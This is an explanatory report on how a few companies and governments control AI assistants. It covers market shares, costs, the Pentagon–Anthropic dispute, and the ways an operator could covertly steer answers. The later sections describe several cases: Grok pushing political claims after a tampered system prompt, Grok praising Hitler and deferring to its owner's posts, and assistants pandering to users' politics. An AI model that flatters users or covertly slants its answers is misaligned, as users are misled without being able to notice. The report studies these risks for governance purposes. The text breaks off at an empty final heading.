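# Concentrated control of AI systems and the power to influence society through them

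## Who controls the AI systems that people talk to?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Gemini, from Google. More than a billion people use such programs, and a few companies run the computers that produce the answers. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies should guide and limit AI, worry that whoever runs those computers could influence what users believe, how they vote and eventually who governs them.

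A tenant whose city is about to vote on a rent cap might ask an AI assistant whether the cap is a good idea. The reply might include arguments on both sides and a couple of studies, but the tenant would not see that people at the company behind the assistant had settled much of it beforehand. For instance, they decide whether the assistant may give an opinion on political questions and how it should treat mixed evidence. The company may not intend to influence the vote. The assistant has to answer somehow, and choices made without any thought of rent caps can still tilt the answer. But a company that wanted the cap to fail could use the same kinds of choices to tilt the answer deliberately, and the tenant would have little chance of noticing.

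### From a message to an answer

The tenant's message travels from the phone to a set of servers. The operator is the company or state body that runs those servers and can change how the system answers. Before passing the message on, the operator's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually never sees. These instructions describe the role the assistant should play and the subjects it should handle with care. The software may also add earlier parts of the conversation, stored notes about the user and the results of a web search.

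All of this text goes to the model, a very long list of numbers called weights. Chips in a data centre break the text into small pieces, combine them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produce a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In symbols, the answer *a* comes from a probability distribution *p*(*a* | *s*, *c*, *m*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *c* for the added context and *m* for the user's message. The operator writes or selects nearly everything in this expression except *m*, which the user writes.

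In training, the developer first adjusts a model's weights until it predicts text well across an enormous body of writing. At that point the model can continue a text in almost any voice and with almost any opinion. Post-training then shapes how it behaves and what it will say. People or other models grade sample answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. Whoever writes the grading instructions therefore decides many things, including what counts as a fair answer about rent caps.

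An operator can also replace the model behind an app. From October 9, 2026, Google limited people with free Gemini accounts to one model, Flash-Lite, instead of three. Rijo (2026) noted in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google gave no reason in its help documentation. Cost is the most likely motive. One company's decision changed which model a very large number of people got answers from.

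Open-weight models let users partly avoid this control. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model at home, write its system prompt and train it further. Nobody else then controls the user's copy, although the developer's post-training still affects how the model behaves until someone changes it. Few people run models themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs an app, and people who use the app depend on DeepSeek's servers just as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI's.

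### The layers of control

Several companies influence the answer the tenant gets, but they do not all control it in the same sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that it requires a working loop in which the controller can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. This is a useful test for assistants because some of the companies can only switch an assistant off, while others can decide what it tells the tenant.

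Chips are the lowest layer. Nvidia designs most of the chips that run AI models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and has begun to place them in customers' data centres as well as its own, according to NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). A chip supplier can cripple an operator by refusing to sell to it, but cannot see users' conversations or change the AI's answers.

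A few companies also control much of the data-centre capacity that AI developers rent, the largest being Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The business is growing fast. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, to $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A cloud provider can cut off a customer, and it has physical control of the machines that store the customer's model weights, though contracts and technical barriers normally prevent it from accessing what the customer runs on them.

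The model developer holds the weights and does the post-training. In the United States the main developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic (which makes the assistant Claude), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI; in China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The app is a separate layer, and whoever runs it writes the system prompt, sees the conversations and chooses the model. Usually one company does both jobs, but Microsoft built its assistant Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, and many smaller firms rent a model and put their own name on it. In those cases two companies can change the answer, and the user may have heard of only one. These two layers matter most for the content of answers, because only the organisations that run them can read what users ask, judge the replies and change them.

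Google operates at all four layers. It designs chips, runs data centres, trains the model and puts it into an app, a search engine and a phone operating system. George Colville, who worked on a report about AI agents for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, lists 29 Google products around Gemini and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, many of which steer users toward the company's other services. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) expects the companies' grip on users to tighten as assistants become agents that shop, book and deal with public offices for people. This is an advocate's forecast, and it depends on users finding it hard to switch.

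A government can influence AI companies by banning a product, demanding records, signing or cancelling a large contract, or privately pressuring a chief executive. It can also run an assistant itself. Most of the largest operators are subject to the United States government. Chinese developers are subject to their own government, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the two governments can influence largely separate sets of operators.

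### Users and market shares

OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Adam Fry, who heads its consumer products, gave that number in an interview on November 2, 2026, and said that 200 million of them had joined within two months (Sina, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). At a briefing a month later, the company repeated the figure and said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve weekly users (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

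Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on October 28 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. ChatGPT's count is weekly, which leaves out people who used it in the past month but not in the past week, so its lead over Gemini is larger than the 1.2 to 1 ratio of the two totals. But many people use Google's models without opening the Gemini app. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had over a billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Google has not said how many people use both.

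These are the companies' own counts. Market researchers offer a rough check on them, since each measures something different. Fortune (2026) published market shares from Apptopia, an analytics firm that tracks apps. Sensor Tower, a rival firm, estimates users worldwide, and the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) summarized its figures. The audience-measurement company Comscore counts the prompts, or messages, that people in the United States send to seven assistants. Rijo reported Comscore's results and noted that the company had not disclosed its panel size or a margin of error.

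| What the share measures | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | ChatGPT earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App market, Apptopia (Fortune) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | 69.1% (January 2025) |
| Users worldwide, Sensor Tower (Digital Applied) | End of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 65.3% (December 2024) |
| US prompts, Comscore (Rijo) | June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 70% (January 2026) |

All three series show ChatGPT losing about 20 percentage points and Gemini in second place. Claude came third in Sensor Tower's count, with 10.3%. The remaining assistants have far smaller audiences. Comscore recorded 33.9 million American desktop visitors to ChatGPT in March 2026, against 5 million for Copilot, 1.7 million for xAI's Grok and 0.4 million for DeepSeek.

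Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares. On Sensor Tower's figures, the three largest assistants alone give 46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3², or about 3,026. Under the merger guidelines that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. In December 2024 ChatGPT alone contributed about 4,260, so the market has become less concentrated but is still well above that threshold.

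The input data have limitations. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May, while Alphabet announced 950 million in July, and two months of growth can hardly explain the gap. Sensor Tower's shares also appear to be percentages of the combined user totals for all assistants, which count a person who uses two assistants twice. The shares therefore cannot show how many people rely on a single assistant, which matters most for judging influence.

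### Elites and the three kinds of controller

An elite here means a small group with far more political or economic power than most people, such as company heads, large owners and rulers. Control of AI is concentrated when very few people can decide how widely used systems behave and little outside their circle can check them. Both conditions are necessary, and market shares are relevant only to the first. Control would still be concentrated among ten competing operators if one government dictated to all of them. It might not be concentrated with only two operators if courts, outside inspectors and the operators' own staff could reliably find and stop abuses.

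*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse is deliberate harm by people. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that neither its makers nor its users intended. Systemic risks arise from the way AI becomes part of society, without anyone having to plan them. Grey and Segerie count the concentration of power as a systemic risk, but an operator who deliberately tilts an assistant's answer on rent caps is also misusing it. Ordinary commercial growth can concentrate control, and someone can then use that control for their own purposes. Grey and Segerie expect such overlaps between categories.

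It matters a great deal who changes an AI assistant's behavior. An employee acting alone, such as an engineer with access to the system prompt or the training data, may be able to change how the assistant answers within hours. But the change goes against the employer's wishes, so the engineer has to hide it from colleagues, and anyone who finds it can undo it. Chin and colleagues would call the engineer a sub-entity, meaning a part of a larger body that has goals separate from that body's, and would say the company had lost some control over its own product.

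A company's leaders don't need to hide a change to an AI system from their own chain of command. They can assign whole teams to it, present the result as policy and keep it in place for years. Requiring two engineers to approve every change would stop an employee acting alone, but it would do little to stop a chief executive who employs both engineers. The restraints on leaders are mostly outside their direct command: customers can leave, staff can resign or talk to the press, and regulators and courts can intervene.

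A government can reach every operator in its territory at once, and it needs no technical skill to do so, only the power to punish refusal. It also has police and soldiers, and often has considerable influence over the bodies that are supposed to check it. But officials who want to slant the answers generally need the cooperation of a company whose engineers know how to do it, and those engineers may leak the request. The three can also combine, as when a ruler's ally owns the company.

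### How experiments report influence

Researchers test whether an AI assistant can change people's minds by randomly assigning some people to talk with a persuasive AI and others to talk with a neutral one, so that the groups differ on average only in the conversation they had. If 43% of the first group then support a policy and 40% of the second do, the effect is 3 percentage points. When people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. For example, a shift of 5 points when the standard deviation is 25 is an effect of 0.2. Because chance can also produce differences, researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval around the 3-point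 effect runs from about −1.3 to 7.3 points, which includes zero, so there may be no effect. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points.

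## How do economic and military competition concentrate control?

Competition normally limits a company's power because dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. This is true in AI too, but competition there also rewards companies that spend sums few others can raise and that bundle their assistants with products people already use. Governments also compete for the best models and try to keep them from rivals. Control can end up with very few people even if none of them set out to influence voters.

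### High fixed costs and cheap copies

A developer pays much of a model's cost before the first user sends a message, because it needs chips, electricity, researchers and many experiments that fail. Once it has the trained weights, it can copy them to another data centre for almost nothing. The average yearly cost per user is *F*/*n* + *c*, where *F* is what the developer spends in a year regardless of how many people use the model, *n* is the number of users and *c* is the cost of answering one user's questions for a year.

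If *F* were $10 billion and *c* were $10, a company with a billion users would spend $20 on each of them, while a company with 50 million users would spend $210 on each to offer an equally good model. The larger company could charge $30 and make a profit, but the smaller one would lose $180 per customer at that price. The larger company could then put its profit into a better model, which would attract more users. Economists call the larger company's cost advantage economies of scale. It is weaker for AI than for most software because *c* is well above zero. Every answer uses chips and electricity, so a company that doubles its users needs roughly twice as many machines to serve them.

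*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion for the same four companies in 2025. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

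Alphabet and Meta are now spending more cash than their businesses bring in. They can do so for a while because they earn so much from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, so they depend on investors and on the cloud companies that rent them machines. If revenue from AI is lower than expected, the companies with other income are the most likely to survive, which would make the market more concentrated.

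### Control of distribution

A company also has to get its assistant to users. Google can build Gemini into Android phones and the Chrome browser, so people may start using it without choosing it. A start-up has to persuade them to install an app, which may not have access to every phone feature that Google's assistant can use. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) warns that consumer AI services could "tip", meaning that one company gets so far ahead that it might take the whole market. In April 2026 the European Commission drafted measures that would make Google open Android to rival services, and Bruegel regards them as the first important test of whether European regulators will prevent tipping.

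Some platform owners have already shut competitors out. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* reports that Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own, and that the Italian competition authority and the European Commission responded with interim measures. A company that never opens its platform gets the same result without attracting an investigation. Lawfare reports that Amazon also blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms so that AI search companies such as Glean could not use data from Slack, its workplace chat service.

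Owning a platform does not guarantee an assistant a large audience, and it seems to help most when the competing assistants are about equally good. OpenAI built the largest audience of any assistant without a phone operating system, while Copilot still has a small share even though Microsoft put it into Windows and Office.

### Stored memory and the cost of switching

A tenant who has used one assistant for two years may have told it about a difficult landlord, a salary and a medical condition, and would have to tell a rival assistant all of this again. The tenant will switch only if the rival, once it knows just as much, would be better by enough to outweigh the time spent and the memory lost in switching. The current assistant's operator can therefore raise its price, show more advertising or give worse answers to some extent before it loses this customer.

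Stored memory makes *s* grow with use. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* notes that an AI agent acts more effectively the more it knows about its user. According to AI Frontiers' *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies*, models are becoming commodities and the large companies are now racing to own the conversation histories, documents and other context that make a model useful to a particular person. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, say the key challenge is giving companies an incentive to make this memory portable.

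Competition sometimes provides that incentive. In March 2026 Google announced that Gemini could import chats and memories from other chatbots. A challenger has good reason to help users switch to its product, but a market leader has much less reason to help them leave. A personal blog post about the announcement, *When AI becomes portable, the gatekeepers get stronger* (2026), argues that easier switching between models gives more power to whoever controls the device or software people use to reach them. Regulators can also require portability, as discussed in a later section.

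Even if customers could switch freely, the operator would probably not lose them over a slight slant in what the assistant tells the tenant about rent caps. People leave a product because of faults they notice, such as a higher price or slow answers, and a slight slant is hard to notice.

### Personal agents as a gateway

*New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, an Open Markets Institute report that George Colville worked on, applies these points to personal agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released consumer agents since mid-2026. Colville writes that the companies want a single assistant to replace dozens of apps and websites, including those people use to read news and write to friends.

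The report argues that companies that already own email, calendars, browsers and marketplaces have an advantage because they can connect an agent to these services in ways no newcomer can. People then come to rely on that agent and find it hard to leave. A dominant company could charge shops a commission on every sale, put its advertisers' products first, set prices according to what it knows about each buyer, or select the news people see. Colville also describes a political danger that does not depend on persuasion. The company that runs an agent could coerce people who depend on it to reach essential services.

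Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, also expect agents owned by platforms to deepen surveillance and entrench the largest companies. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) predicts the opposite. An agent can translate between data formats and operate websites designed for humans, so it can move data between two services even if their owners never built a connection. The paper argues that this makes it easy to leave any company's products and makes interoperability "effectively unavoidable".

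The technical half of that prediction is plausible, since agents already operate ordinary websites. "Unavoidable" is too strong, because platform owners can block outside agents or forbid them in their terms of service, as Amazon and Salesforce have done. Colville accepts that the dangers are smaller where people can change agents easily. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether platform owners will be able to keep other companies' agents out, which will depend heavily on courts and regulators.

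### Rivalry for attention

Most ChatGPT users do not pay for a subscription. A company can earn money from them by showing advertisements, taking a commission on their purchases or eventually persuading them to subscribe, and all of these work better with people who come back often. Advertising revenue is roughly the number of users, times the hours each spends, times the advertisements shown per hour, times the price of each advertisement. A company that loses half an hour of a user's day to a rival therefore loses the advertising revenue from that half hour.

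Companies improve AI assistants by giving two versions to random groups of users and keeping the one that does better. Suppose one version agrees with users slightly more often, and 62% of its users return the next day, compared with 60% for the other. The company keeps the more agreeable version. After a hundred such trials, it may have an assistant that is very good at keeping users and winning their trust, although no employee decided that it should flatter anyone. An owner who later wanted political influence would already have a large audience that returned every day and talked freely about its opinions.

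The same incentives discourage open partisanship. If an assistant campaigned for one party, many supporters of the other would leave, and advertisers would probably follow. Competition therefore builds an audience that companies could influence politically, but they would lose revenue by doing so openly. Companies that sell mainly to businesses have less to gain from the hours people spend using their assistants.

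### Why rival states want authority over AI

Governments have another reason to want control of AI concentrated. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarizes an article by Emanuele Rossi, who observes that states command armies and make laws but depend on AI that they often neither develop nor own. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held bilateral meetings with heads of government, much like a visiting head of state.

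Rossi also points out that a lead in AI could disappear before armed forces get any use from it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results, from different tests, put it close to American models that were only two months older. Armed forces may need more than eight months to test a model and fit it into their operations. Officials therefore have a reason to seek early access, work with a few trusted companies and object to contract terms that might slow them down. A government could go further and pool the country's chips and researchers in one programme under its own command.

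Rivalry also encourages secrecy. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

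A company that wants to prevent distillation can monitor its customers more closely, limit who can use its best model, or keep that model private. Limiting access or keeping the model private also means that fewer outsiders can examine it for a hidden slant.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest fight over authority so far has been between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them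 but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

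Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3, the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote in an email that the two sides were "very close".

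Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. Michael had written in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, or see what military users typed. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test any replacement model first. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them.

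On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over its use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On the free-speech claim, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints that passage.

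The rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as skilful control, which requires no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

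The courts also looked at Anthropic's influence over Claude at different stages. Lin found that the company could do very little after delivering the model, while Katsas considered what it had done earlier, in training. A developer that has already settled in training what a model will refuse can affect how it behaves on someone else's computers without secret access. In this respect the majority's account of a developer's power is technically sound, whether or not its legal conclusion is right.

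But the same account fits every developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The America First Policy Institute defends the broad reading in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, replies that the ruling lets the government treat ordinary licence terms as a threat.

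Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree to, given its record in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, companies will have less power to restrain the government's own use of AI. Competition between companies added to the pressure. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal just as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. But the ruling gives officials no authority over what Claude tells the public. Using the Defense Production Act would have come closer to giving them that authority, because the government would have dictated the terms on which a developer supplies its model.

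### A racing game

A simple game shows how two governments could both centralize AI even if both would prefer not to. Each can share control among several companies and independent overseers, or centralize it in one secret programme. The numbers are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the governments themselves, with government A's result first.

| | B shares control | B centralizes |
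|---|---|---|
| **A shares control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A centralizes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shares, A gets 4 by centralizing and 3 by sharing. If B centralizes, A gets 2 by centralizing and 1 by sharing. A is one point better off centralizing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore centralize and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both shared. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to share would not solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

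Now suppose centralizing alone yields only 2.5. If B shares, A does better by sharing as well, with 3 against 2.5. If B centralizes, A should still centralize. Both outcomes are now stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B sharing. A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from sharing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from centralizing. Sharing is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A government that is 60% confident its rival will share would therefore centralize, even though it would prefer that both share. Reliable ways to check what the other side is doing could raise that confidence, while secrecy lowers it.

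Even with the original numbers, governments can sustain cooperation if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each government can see what the other did and would respond to any centralizing by centralizing permanently. A government that centralizes first then gains one point in that round and loses one in every later round, so sharing is at least as good as long as each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This fails if a government expects one round to settle everything, for instance because self-improving AI would give the winner a permanent lead.

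The numbers leave out the people who live under these governments. They also apply only to leaders who see centralizing as a drawback. A ruler who wants control for its own sake might prefer the outcome where both centralize, and would need a foreign rival only to justify centralizing.

### Forces that spread control

Neither the United States nor China is close to having a single secret programme. American companies compete fiercely with one another, and Chinese developers publish some of their best models for anyone to download. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and a month later the model led the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Open-weight models remain some months behind the strongest closed models.

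Open weights weaken economies of scale. A newcomer can start from a published model and avoid most of the fixed cost *F*. Several companies can run the same model for customers, and competition between them pushes the price down toward the cost of the machines and electricity. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models, according to a congressional report that The Record (2026) covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. In the racing game, good open-weight models reduce the reward for being the only side to centralize, because a rival can catch up sooner.

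This force depends on decisions that a few people can reverse. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. The Republican committee chairs behind the congressional report want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, although they also want the United States to build up its own open models. Most consumers also just use whatever model is in an app.

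New companies can still enter the market. xAI, backed by Elon Musk, and DeepSeek, funded by a Chinese hedge fund, both started in 2023 and had competitive models within two years. Their audiences in the United States are still small, which suggests that building a good model is now easier than winning users. ChatGPT's falling share shows that a leader's position isn't secure, but Google, which already had billions of users for its other products, has gained the most. Open-source agents are also available, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, though OpenAI has since hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger.

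Companies can also choose to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A leading developer can evidently hold back for a few weeks without a rival doing the same, though giving up its lead would be a much larger sacrifice.

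## What can an operator change in an assistant?

The people who control an assistant could steer it with mostly the same methods they use to improve it. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts these methods into filtering the training data, post-training, and controls that act while the model runs. Filtering the data takes enormous computing resources and changes a model most deeply. Rewriting the system prompt requires almost no resources and takes effect at once, but its effect is shallower.

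No company publishes how many employees each kind of change requires, so the numbers below are rough estimates based on how developers usually divide the work. Hidden steering is an operator's undisclosed effort to shift users' views through ordinary answers. The number of employees involved matters there because anyone who knows about the effort could refuse to help or talk to a journalist.

### Training data

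A model learns from its training text what has happened in the world and what people say about it. If a developer removed most articles that defend rent caps, the model would have less to draw on when the tenant asked for arguments in favour. Dozens of people may collect, filter and test the data, but one or two could add websites to an exclusion list without telling the others why. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since developers rarely publish their data and an answer doesn't show which articles were removed.

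In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, the retrained model's answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time. After training on 64,000 items, its answers described China as democratic, while the original's described it as an autocracy. Because the researchers added this text to a finished model, it probably had more influence than it would have had within a huge training set.

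### Post-training

A company could tell its graders to mark down answers that treat rent caps as reasonable. The model would then lean against rent caps even in conversations unlike any the graders had seen. Ball and Hackemann point out that a company can also choose graders who share its views. Some developers instead write a set of principles and have a model grade answers against them, so changing the model's slant may take only an edit to that document and a new round of training.

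Perhaps five to twenty people would have to cooperate. The graders would not have to be among them, because each sees only a small part of the work. Outsiders can compare the answers of successive versions, but they cannot see the grading instructions unless the company publishes them. Even then, they cannot be sure that the company used no other instructions.

### The system prompt and Grok

One engineer with the right access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, though many companies require a colleague to approve the change. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the assistant that xAI runs on Elon Musk's social network X, began talking about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks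 on white farmers.

xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it had got around the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stricter checks on employees and a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and IT-Online reports that it also began publishing Grok's system prompts.

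SpaceDaily notes that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". The change matched the owner's stated views, but that does not establish who ordered it. Users noticed within hours because Grok kept raising the subject where it made no sense. If the new prompt had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

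The later changes were official. In July 2025, after Musk had criticized Grok for "parroting legacy media", xAI instructed it to assume that some information from the media is biased, according to Fortune (2025). Grok also told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". When it named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization on another occasion, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

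The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions from a survey organization under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political*. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). An instruction to be "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler. Musk could change the slant of many answers overnight, but he could not control it precisely.

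### Choice of sources

When an assistant searches the web, the operator's software selects and ranks the pages the model receives. If an answer relies on three studies, the operator can reverse its conclusion by selecting three others, and every sentence may still be accurate. A few search engineers could arrange this and describe it as a quality improvement. Users can check the links in the answer but not the pages the software excluded.

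In July 2025 the news agency AFP asked Grok 4 whether people should colonize Mars. Grok first looked up Elon Musk's latest posts about this and gave his opinion as its main answer, SpaceDaily reports. The researcher Jeremy Howard saw it check Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and the Palestinians. AFP and Howard could see this only because Grok displayed the steps of its research. The tests do not show that xAI planned this, because a model might look up its owner's opinions without being told to.

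### Memory and unequal treatment

If a tenant once complained to an assistant about a landlord, the assistant's stored notes may make its next answer more favourable to rent caps. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used AI-written personas who hinted at their politics. Both assistants adjusted how far they agreed, how confidently they stated facts and which news sources they recommended. They moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The audit tested clues within a conversation, but an assistant could use stored notes in the same way.

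Training an assistant to please its users could produce this behaviour without anyone planning it. An operator could also use what it knows about users to influence them. For a field experiment described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an assistant that argued against each participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Supporters and opponents used the same app but got opposite arguments.

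An operator could give a slanted version of its assistant to a small group of voters and nobody else. A few engineers could set this up, since companies already show different versions to different groups of users. This kind of steering is probably the hardest for outsiders to detect, because a researcher who opens a test account sees only how the operator treats that account.

### Refusals, omissions and suggested topics

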